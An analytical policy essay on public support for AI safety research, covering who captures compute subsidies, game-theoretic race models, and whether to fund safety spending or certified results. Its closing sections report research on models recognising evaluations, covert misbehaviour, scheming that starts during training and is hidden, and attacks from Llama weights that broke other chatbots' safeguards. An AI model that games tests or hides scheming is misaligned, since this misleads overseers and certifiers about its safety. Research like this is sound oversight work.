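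The size of the cluster seems to matter. Tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising for larger ones with fast connections. Musk has chips to rent, so he isn't a neutral source. If the pattern is real, it helps public schemes, since most academic safety research needs only small clusters. When sellers have idle chips, they can meet extra demand without raising prices, so researchers keep most of the value of a voucher. None of these figures gives a value for S, because demand and supply were both changing at once.

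Small customers also pay higher prices. SpaceX's price cut only brought them closer to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google's parent company already had. A scheme that gives each researcher a separate voucher may therefore pay close to the highest market price, while a government that rented compute for all of them could negotiate a lower one.

A compute subsidy that raises chip rents transfers money from some of the largest developers to others. OpenAI and Anthropic lose when they renew their rental contracts at higher prices, while Google, which rents chips to others, can gain.

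### Safety researchers

Researchers are harder to supply than chips because new ones need years of training, although an experienced machine-learning engineer can move into safety much sooner. But the largest developers want to hire the same engineers to make their models more capable, so universities and non-profit groups have to compete with the salaries those developers pay.

Suppose 500 safety researchers earn $200,000 each, a total of $100 million. The government adds $20 million in grants, enough to hire 100 more people at current pay. If the elasticity of labour supply, S, is 0.5 and existing employers keep their salary budgets fixed, pay rises to about $226,000 and the field grows by only about 32 people. The grants employ 89 researchers, but 57 of them would otherwise have worked for the existing employers. If S is 3, because engineers can easily switch from other fields, the field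 grows by about 72.

So a list of 89 funded researchers would greatly overstate what the government had achieved. It also matters who loses the 57. A large developer could raise its salary budget to keep its staff, but a small non-profit without a grant probably couldn't. The public money could then weaken an independent group already doing safety work.

Scholarships and retraining can make the supply of researchers more flexible by adding people to the field, whereas salary grants mainly add competition for those already in it. AI systems may also take over some of the work. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. If the same happens in safety research, computing will make up more of its cost, and the shortage of people will matter less.

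### The dispute over the US research resource

In October 2021, before NAIRR existed, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research groups that study technology's effects on society, urged its planners to reconsider the whole idea. They argued that only the large technology companies could supply enough computing power in the short or medium term. The government would have to license it from them, so a scheme meant to "democratize" AI research would send public money to the companies that dominated it.

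The two groups also objected to researchers' dependence on the cloud companies. These companies provide the software and working environments for experiments, and researchers who come to depend on them may find it harder to work anywhere else. The groups also thought that a larger role in public research would make the companies harder to regulate. They wanted the government to spend the money on scholarships, fellowships for people who study AI's social effects, and public consultation.

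Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI had led the call for the resource. Daniel Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan of Stanford replied in *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, published in The Hill, that private companies already dominated AI research and that academics would fall further behind without public computing. They proposed that the government pay for commercial cloud credits while it built a public cloud for the long term. Many universities had found that commercial services cost three to eight times as much as building their own systems.

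NAIRR still depends heavily on companies, as AI Now and Data & Society expected, but it also offers some of the public computing that the Stanford researchers wanted. AI Now's Sarah Myers West told Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) that the companies often limited who could use their free offers and for what research. She still expected the money in a full-scale scheme to flow to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and from them to Nvidia.

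The incidence formula supports her view of where the money would go, but the amounts are small. The full scheme would have cost $2.6 billion, a little over two days of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its late-2026 rate. That is too little to do much to entrench the company. Researchers' dependence on the companies' tools and terms is the more serious worry, because it can grow even when the computing is free.

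A public cloud would solve only part of this problem. The government would stop paying a cloud company's profit margin and could set its own terms of access, but it would still have to buy the chips, and Britain's Isambard-AI uses Nvidia's. Recent prices suggest, at least for now, that chips stay useful for longer than Stanford's John Etchemendy expected when he warned that a government-built supercomputer centre would be obsolete within a few years. Asianet Newsable reports that even Nvidia's six-year-old A100 chips cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January, so a university that had bought some in 2020 would still have useful hardware.

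## Does cheaper compute make competing developers safer, and is it better to support one or many?

A developer that pays less for compute can spend the savings on safety work or on a more capable model. Competition pushes it towards the more capable model, which may be harder to make safe. In formal models of this competition, cheaper compute for everyone can raise or lower the risk of a disaster, and a modest subsidy for one developer can do harm even when an enormous one would help. In most of the models, having fewer rivals is safer. But they leave out market power, political influence and other harms of concentration, so they aren't enough to decide whether a government should back the leading developer.

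### A contest with a shared risk

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built the model that bears most directly on compute subsidies. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. Performance (p) helps it to win the market. Safety (s) is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. Compute produces both:

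p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute that go to performance and to safety, and B and A describe how productively the developer uses them. One percent more compute for performance raises performance by β percent, and one percent more compute for safety raises the odds of safety by α percent. The remaining exponent, θ, is the strength of the trade-off. One percent more performance lowers the odds of safety by θ percent, unless the developer adds compute for safety. A high θ means a large safety tax, which is the sacrifice a developer makes to keep its system safe. A negative θ means that better performance makes safety easier. This may be true of self-driving cars, which few customers would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

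Many experiments support the performance equation, since neural networks have improved along this kind of curve as researchers added compute. There is much less evidence for the safety equation, mainly results from a few safety benchmarks.

A developer's chance of winning (q) is its share of total performance, so one with twice its only rival's performance wins two times in three. The winner collects a prize worth 1, provided nobody causes a disaster. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each developer an amount d, whoever caused it. If σ is the chance that no disaster happens, a developer expects to earn

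σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_p + X_s)

Each developer pays for all of its own safety work, but its rivals share the benefit of a lower chance of disaster. Better performance brings the developer a private gain, because it takes part of the prize from those rivals.

Jensen and colleagues combined the developers' risks in two ways. With independent risks, any developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins, so two developers that are each 90 percent safe have an 81 percent chance of avoiding one. With winner-only risk, only the winner's system is dangerous, so the same pair has a 90 percent chance. Independent risks suit accidents that could happen in any laboratory, while winner-only risk suits dangers from whichever system ends up running much of the economy.

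The developers choose at the same time, and the model is in equilibrium when none of them would gain by changing its choice alone. Jensen and colleagues found no general formula for this equilibrium, so they computed it by repeatedly working out each developer's best reply to the others until the choices stopped changing. They tested each claim at a finite set of values for α, β, θ and the other quantities, and accepted it if it held at every point. They did not prove their four main claims, so an exception could lie between the points they checked.

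### When cheaper compute lowers safety

Substituting the performance equation into the safety equation shows how a developer's compute determines its safety:

s = (A / B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

Suppose compute gets cheaper and the developer multiplies both amounts by c. Its odds of safety then change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

The odds of a safe outcome rise if α is greater than θβ, or equivalently if θ is less than α/β. If θ is greater than α/β, the extra performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety work increases it. Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold applies in equilibrium when the developers are identical, with more expensive compute making a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ exceeds α/β. This held for both ways of combining risk.

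If α and β are both 0.5, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its performance, and the threshold for θ is 1. The table starts from odds of 9 to 1 and doubles the compute for both purposes.

| θ | Odds after doubling | One developer's chance of avoiding disaster | Chance that two such developers both avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.7 to 1 | 91% | 84% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 81% |
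| 1.5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% | 78% |

Doubling both inputs gives the direction of the effect but overstates its size, because developers also change how they divide their compute. As a system becomes safer, additional safety work prevents less harm, so the developer moves some compute from safety to performance, and it does the reverse as the system becomes more dangerous. Suppose there are two identical developers with independent risks, a disaster does each of them harm worth half the prize, and the price of compute halves. In the model, each developer's safety then falls from 90 to 89.4 percent when θ is 1.5, and rises from 90 to 91.0 percent when θ is 0.5.

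The policy advice therefore depends on θ, which nobody has measured. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence from 2022 that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve at similar rates as they grow. This suggests a mild trade-off, but the harmlessness of a chatbot's answers is weak evidence of whether a developer can keep control of a far more capable agent. If control quickly gets harder as models improve, a general compute subsidy for frontier developers would make them less safe, even if they spent part of it on safety.

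The price in the model is what developers actually pay, so if suppliers capture most of a subsidy by raising their prices, the subsidy will have little effect on safety, good or bad.

### Support for one developer

A government could instead lower the price of compute for a single developer. According to Jensen and colleagues, if the price falls far enough, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent, as long as developers lose something in a disaster. The other developers become practically unable to compete, so the favoured one no longer needs extra performance to stay ahead and can spend its nearly free compute on safety.

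Smaller subsidies can have the opposite effect. Unless θ is low, the chance of a safe outcome first falls as one developer's price drops, and recovers only when the subsidy becomes very large. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary of the work, says that evenly matched rivals are less safe than a dominant developer, but that a small lead can be especially bad because a developer that is only slightly behind may find it worthwhile to catch up by cutting its safety work.

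*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that developers who fall behind cut corners on safety. But the race was short and simplified, the risks were to the individual player and not to everyone, and the pattern comes from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered.

The result about very large subsidies has two weaknesses as a guide to policy. First, it assumes that the prize has a fixed value. If a better model is worth more, as it usually is to paying customers, a dominant developer still has a reason to press on, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim is then no longer strictly true. Second, the subsidy required is too large to be practical. The $5 billion that US agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission equals a little over four days of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in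 late 2026. Given entirely to one of the largest developers, it would probably leave that company's rivals, including those abroad, in the race and provide only a small edge, which the model implies is dangerous.

A government with a modest budget would have to choose whom to help. It could support the developer that gets more performance from the same compute, which in practice will often be the incumbent. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one twice as productive as the other, when a subsidy halves the price of compute for one or both. If the trade-off between safety and performance is fairly steep, subsidising the more productive developer is safer. Its larger lead reduces the competitive pressure on it, so it can do more safety work, whereas subsidising the weaker developer narrows the gap and leads both to do less. If the trade-off is very steep, subsidising neither is safest.

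The advice can reverse if θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety anyway, and a subsidy that widens the gap pushes the weaker one to take risks, so helping the weaker developer is safer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is safer whenever θ is above −1, which excludes only cases where better performance makes safety much easier. These results compare recipients of the same subsidy, so they support choosing the leader over the laggard in many cases but don't show that the subsidy is better than no subsidy.

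A government might prefer to help whichever developer takes safety more seriously, but whether this works depends on what "seriously" means. Jensen and colleagues first treated it as a belief about how hard safety is. One developer correctly believes that A is 10, while its rival believes A is higher and so overestimates how much a little safety work achieves. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is wildly overconfident, subsidising the cautious developer is safer. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, it can be safer to subsidise the rival. When the risks are independent, the result for a wildly overconfident rival no longer holds.

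They also considered two developers that agree about how hard safety is, but one thinks a disaster would be worse. Subsidising the more worried developer often backfires, because the other responds to falling behind by cutting safety, and the worried one may not be able to make up for it. Subsidising the less worried developer reduces the pressure on it, and its worried rival will not sacrifice much safety to compete. In one example, where one developer considered a disaster twice as bad as the other did, subsidising the less worried developer was safer at every value of θ they tried. When safety work was ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidising the more worried developer was safer at high values of θ.

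A public official would struggle to use these results, because a company's statements about risk may show that it is concerned but rarely show whether it thinks safety is difficult, a disaster would do great harm, or both. The results also assume that developers want to win and value safety because a disaster would spoil the prize. An organisation that cared only about safety would behave differently, and funding it would carry less of this risk.

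A discount on chips also gives the government no control over whether developers use them for safety or performance. Jensen's summary concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### How the number of rivals changes the race

Jensen and colleagues mostly studied pairs of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens as the number grows. In its model, firms compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

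Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI, allowing for catastrophe, turns from positive to negative. The firms still race even then. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that this is because a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

A general subsidy gives every firm more resources and always brings AGI sooner. It can also improve safety if the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm then has room to pursue safety alongside capability, but above that number it increases risk. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

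In Jensen and colleagues' model, by contrast, whether cheaper compute makes developers safer depends on how quickly safety gets harder. To justify cheap compute for frontier developers on safety grounds, a government would ideally know both θ and the critical number of firms, but it currently knows neither.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on the pressure that each additional rival creates. Gan's developers choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Slower progress allows more time for safety research. A developer accepts another month of delay only if this cuts the danger by at least

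N × δ + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers and δ is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Adding a developer raises the hurdle in two ways. Each developer now counts a smaller share of the danger it creates, and there is one more rival from which to take the prize. (π falls as N grows, but not by enough to cancel this.)

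| Developers | Danger a month's delay must remove | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The probabilities are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent risk for three developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on research. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also assumed that an extra developer adds no danger of its own if everyone's research share stays the same. If each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall as developers join, but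 total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

The direction of these results matters more than their size. Going from three developers to two cuts risk by 22 points, while a rule that binds all three cuts it by 69. With N = 1 the hurdle shrinks to δ, as it does under a common rule, so a single developer would go as slowly as a fully coordinated industry. A government that paid to eliminate one of three rivals would gain much less, because the other two would still race.

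Restraint by one favoured developer has similar limits. If one of Gan's three developers slows to the coordinated pace alone, the others cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. That lowers risk to 57 percent and achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are more hopeful, and say that competitors should slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, when three equal developers race and one slows slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would keep without winning it. If it is worth less, they speed up.

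Making safety work more productive brings a similar partial gain. In Gan's calculations, racing developers respond by moving faster, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the reduction in risk.

### Whether rivals can restrain themselves

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the leading firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would, but it still stops before a definite limit whenever the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress.

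How much further competition pushes developers depends on the market. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms share a prize according to their relative capability. With moderate rivalry and rising danger, a monopolist stops after about 1.9 units of development, while two rivals can continue to about 3.5. In another example, where better technology lowers the firms' production costs, the figures are much closer, at 0.51 and 0.59. A monopolist in this model considers only its own lost profits, so it may still go too far for everyone else.

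If news of a stop is slow to reach the other firm, both may race until there is a disaster. Distrust has the same effect, because a firm that thinks its rival will never stop has little reason to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and the leader may slow down to let its rival catch up so that both can then keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival races anyway earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from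 the start.

This suggests spending public money on safety research and monitoring, neither of which requires choosing a winner. Faster safety research widens the range of conditions in which restraint can last, though a race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. Monitoring helps because developers often have more capable models internally than they have released, and the longer this gap stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts.

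In Gan's model, another alternative to backing one firm is for every developer to publish all its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan treats this result as an ideal because real developers publish late and leave out private research, and publication would also reach foreign rivals. Funding open capability research on this basis alone would be unwise.

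Competition can also delay the use of AI. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy a system too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may instead wait for a rival to discover the dangers, so that too few enter. A government that assumes every market is a race could discourage entry where there is already too little.

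### Should a government back the leader?

People who favour supporting the leading developer can argue from the economics of the industry. Vipra and Korinek (2023) observed in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that a leading model is expensive to train but costs little to supply to one more customer. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. If the market will produce only a few leaders anyway, using public money to keep a weaker rival at the frontier may make the race more dangerous and add little lasting competition.

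Vipra and Korinek replied to this kind of argument by distinguishing how many firms there are from how easily they can be challenged. They wanted regulators to stop incumbents from blocking newcomers rather than decide how many developers there should be. Incumbents could block newcomers, for example, by selling below cost, buying up start-ups or using control of cloud computing to favour their own models. A subsidy that happens to leave one firm in front is less troubling if another could still replace it.

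A small group of developers is also easier to monitor and to bring to an agreement. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out, however, that the accord contains no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Having few firms made an agreement possible, but it did not produce the common rule that matters most in Gan's model. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

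Concentration might even make development faster. Vipra and Korinek argue that a few firms with monopoly profits could fund more powerful models sooner than a larger number of firms with thin margins. Their size could also help them get better terms from chip suppliers and hire scarce talent. This challenges the idea that a dominant developer relaxes and turns to safety. A defender of that idea can answer that a monopolist can at least slow down without losing its position. *Racing to Ruin* only partly supports that answer, because all firms in its model move at the same speed until they stop, so it can't show whether a rich monopolist would reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

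A government that backs a leading developer must also decide who will supervise it. Vipra and Korinek propose treating leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety and reliability, reasonable prices and equal access for customers. Public support could give a government more leverage to impose such terms. But a firm with so much at stake has a strong incentive to lobby, and the fewer alternatives a government has, the harder it is to threaten to withdraw support. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is especially damaging here because supporters of concentration rely on regulation to replace the discipline of competition, and concentration can weaken that regulation.

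Relying on one firm also creates dangers that the race models omit. If thousands of businesses build on the same model, they inherit its errors, and an attacker who tampers with its training data can reach all of them. The developer could also cut off customers that compete with it. Having more developers would spread out these risks but can create others, because a careless competitor can undermine a careful leader's work. Vipra and Korinek describe how researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama model to devise attacks that also defeated the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

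The case for supporting a single leader may be weakest where it relies on that developer's judgement. By 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published statements about putting safety first. Vipra and Korinek considered whether this was a reason to let them lead, but noted that both companies still faced pressure for profit and had large technology firms as investors. Good intentions would not be enough anyway, because a developer can misjudge how hard safety is. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer that wrongly believes safety is easy spends too little on it at any given price of compute. If that developer dominates the market, its mistake affects everyone.

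A government could try to be the cautious developer itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can improve outcomes in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. A public project would avoid giving the lead to a company with shareholders, but it would still concentrate power and add a competitor. Gan's results on restraint by a single developer suggest that private rivals might only partly match the project's caution.

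A government can support many organisations without creating many frontier developers. The risk in these models comes from rivals that can win the race, which a university team with a few hundred chips can't do. Grants and public compute for universities, non-profits and government institutes can therefore add to shared safety knowledge without adding another competitor. The models are a reason for caution about funding another frontier developer, but not about providing the small allocations of compute on which most independent safety research depends.

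## Should support pay for safety spending or for safety results?

If a government supports frontier developers, it can tie the money to what they spend on safety or to the level of safety they achieve. An earmarked subsidy pays for inputs, because a developer may use it only for safety work. A certification-based subsidy pays for results, because a developer gets it only if an outside body confirms that it will reach, or has reached, a set level of safety. A penalty is also tied to results, but it charges developers that fall short of that level. In theory, certification and penalties achieve more safety for less public money. But nobody can yet measure the most important kinds of safety well enough to pay for them, so earmarked funding still has a large role.

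### What each instrument costs

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on compute, including $100 million on safety work, and a sensible safety standard would require $130 million. The developer stops at $100 million because each further dollar would bring it less than a dollar of benefit. Its demand for safety compute has an elasticity of 0.5.

An earmarked discount would have to cut the price of safety compute by 41 percent to bring the developer up to the standard. The government would pay $53 million for $30 million of extra work, because the discount also covers work that the developer was already doing. A certification payment only has to cover the developer's loss on the extra work. That work costs $30 million and is worth about $23 million to the developer, so $7 million is enough. A fine of just over $7 million would also work, but it would have to be twice as large if inspectors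 caught only half of all failures.

| Instrument | Government pays | Effect on the developer | What officials must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earmarked discount | $53 million | Gains $46 million | How it used the compute |
| Certification payment | $7 million | Breaks even | Whether it met the standard |
| Penalty | Cost of inspections | Loses $7 million | Whether it met the standard |

These figures ignore competition between developers. Jensen and colleagues compared the three instruments in a follow-up to their race model, and Jensen summarises the comparison in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*. Broadly, all three promote safety better than a general compute discount. Certification subsidies and penalties can be significantly more effective than earmarks, both in cost and in the safety they achieve.

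In their version of certification, a third party audits each developer's spending plan, and developers that pass get a discount on everything they buy, including compute for performance. Because cheaper compute can make developers less safe, the auditor judges how safe a developer will be after it receives the subsidy, and one that planned to use the discount to race ahead would fail. But a discount on all spending favours larger developers. A 1 percent discount would give the developer in the example about $10 million, while one with a budget ten times as large would get about $100 million for meeting the same standard.

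Developers might even welcome a penalty that makes cutting corners unprofitable for everyone, because careful developers would no longer fear losing to careless ones. Jensen points out that developers could prefer a harsher penalty if a mild one would not restrain their competitors.

### When rewards are safer than penalties

Penalties can do harm when the risk is small. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled teams racing for a large prize. A team can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and move s times as fast. If it always skips them, it faces a probability p of a disaster that destroys its own gains. There are three cases:

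- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), the danger is so great that teams learn to be safe without any incentive.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), the teams would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads because it wins races.
- If p is below 1 − 1/s, the extra speed is worth the risk even for the teams as a group.

When skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the dividing lines are at 33 and 78 percent.

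The incentives in this model come from other teams. A safe team can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting its misconduct, or reward a safe one by sharing staff or knowledge to speed it up. Either action also slows the team that takes it. Between the two dividing lines, punishment usually reduced unsafe development at least as much as reward did. Reward did better only when it slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient by much more. Below the lower line, effective punishment held back fast development that would have benefited the group, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the level of risk is unknown, and penalties once there is good evidence that it is high.

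A compute discount is fairly close to the reward in the model, because it speeds up whoever receives it. The model is less reliable on the harm from penalties, because in the model a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. If an accident at a frontier developer also hurt outsiders, speed would be worth the risk in fewer cases and the argument for penalties would be stronger.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied a compromise in which developers choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge, and only those that sign and then break it face sanctions. In their model of a short race, this led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario, whereas blanket sanctions did not. A government could also reward developers for joining with something other than money. Ball (2025), in *A Framework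 for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who opt in to certification should get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. This would save taxpayers money, but some victims of misuse would lose a way to seek compensation.

### More safety spending without more safety

When one company spends more on safety, another may spend less. In Tsoy's model, an AI provider tends to underinvest in safety, and its business customers can add safety training of their own. Suppose a travel agency wants its chatbot to have 100 units of safety training. The provider supplies 40 and the agency adds 60. If an earmarked subsidy persuades the provider to supply 60, the agency cuts its contribution to 40. The provider can show that it did more safety work even though the chatbot is no safer.

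Tsoy's formulas imply that a subsidy to the provider raises total safety training only if customers do none, or if the subsidy is large enough to make them stop. Otherwise, the government should subsidise the customers. An audit that requires a minimum level of training from the provider has the same limitation, although a moderate requirement can still save the industry money by moving training to the provider, which can do it once for everyone. A minimum standard for the finished chatbot avoids this limitation because it applies to the total. Fines for accidents also raise the total. Unlike strict standards and fines, subsidies can raise both safety and profits, but at public expense. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and considers only everyday errors, so the model is a poor guide to loss of control over a frontier system.

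Another kind of replacement happens inside a developer. Over a year or two, its stock of chips is roughly fixed, so extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asked which would be the smaller sacrifice. Gan's model has a hypothetical developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. It faces an illustrative 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months of rapid progress, the same chance as the three racing developers in Gan's other model.

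Raising the safety share to about 15 percent at customers' expense cuts that risk to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early cuts it to 51 percent, at the same total cost to customers. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the early schedule cuts it to 14 percent.

Moving a unit of compute to safety research reduces danger by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when capability research is finished. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers sacrifices less for the same reduction in danger if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once capability research is finished. If every freed chip could serve customers, their share would be 95 percent, so the compute should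 come from them. If none could, their share would stay at 45 percent, and some of the compute should come from capability research too.

This answer depends heavily on the calibration. If capability research starts with more than 63.5 percent of compute, it is the cheaper source no matter how much customers can use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 62 percent of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers. The first figure is below the threshold and the second is above it, but both include free users and internal use as well as research. Different assumptions about how quickly extra service loses value to customers move the threshold to 43 percent or to 240 percent, and anything above 100 percent means that research is always cheaper.

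The regulator in Gan's model can also see and control how a single developer uses its chips, which no government can do today. Still, the model shows why counting safety chips is a poor way to measure what a subsidy achieves. Under Gan's assumptions, doubling the share of chips used for safety from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, and the effect on risk depends on which other uses of its chips the developer cut back.

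### Relabelled work

An earmark works only if officials can tell safety work from everything else. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes a tax credit for safety research based on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged rich drug companies to work on rare diseases they had neglected. Arbel argues that leading AI companies also have enough money but put too little of it into safety. OpenAI, for example, promised its safety team 20 percent of the compute it had secured, but by Arbel's account the team was later left with 1 to 2 percent. A credit could change where companies assign their next engineers or chips.

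Arbel would require audits to guard against relabelling, but also argues that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational and could damage their reputation. This argument addresses diversion better than relabelling, because a company that already trains its models to follow instructions more reliably could call that work safety research without moving any money. Such a claim would be hard to refute because, as Arbel acknowledges, scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability.

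Gan's results suggest that distinguishing these cases is worth some effort. Gan compared rules that a regulator fixes in advance with the best choice for each of 13 versions of how safety research might work. When safety work did not advance capability, risk under the fixed rule was at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best choice. When safety work might advance capability, the gap reached 5.9 points in the baseline where customers can use all the freed chips. Learning beforehand whether safety work also advanced capability closed that gap, but learning whether safety research was unproductive did not.

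### Tests that models can recognise

Paying for results avoids the need to classify spending, but it gives developers a reason to game the test. In the earlier example, a developer that met the standard in return for a $10 million discount would gain about $3 million, but it would gain $8 million if it could pass the test for $2 million without meeting the standard.

In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse and Valet (2024) propose that the EU pay a fixed reward to the first developer to reach each of a series of safety milestones, such as a given level of factual accuracy. They recognise the danger of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. If the test looked for forbidden words, developers could train models to avoid those words and still produce harmful content. Because a model that refused every request would be perfectly safe, they would also require good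 general performance. They would have many people attack each model in different ways, which is harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions.

Models can now often tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, which means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they behave differently as a result.

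There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research that made models misbehave covertly less often but also made them more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test, and a government paying for results would pay as much for that part as for a real improvement. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

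Testing only the finished model may also come too late. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo argues that a model may start scheming partway through training and then learn to hide it. In one of Apollo's experiments, a late version of an OpenAI model put the grader's wishes above the developer's 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier version. A certifier may therefore need access to the training process as well as the finished model.

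### Who could issue the certificates

Outside testers are already short of time and access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some had only days to study a new model instead of the weeks they once had, and that several often shared one connection with a usage cap. Harder tests are also expensive. One company wanted to test whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws, but information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. That pressure would grow if a test result decided whether a company received public money.

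A few groups have gained better access since then. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff and cannot veto their findings. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Experts told Reuters they worried about reviewers' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

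Encrypted testing can solve part of the problem by stopping developers from training on the test questions. In August 2026 the non-profit AVERI tested a small Google model inside an encrypted system, so that Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the model's weights. MINT Research reports that encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing cost, and that most of the expense comes from legal agreements and checking code. But AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and a model could still recognise the questions as a test.

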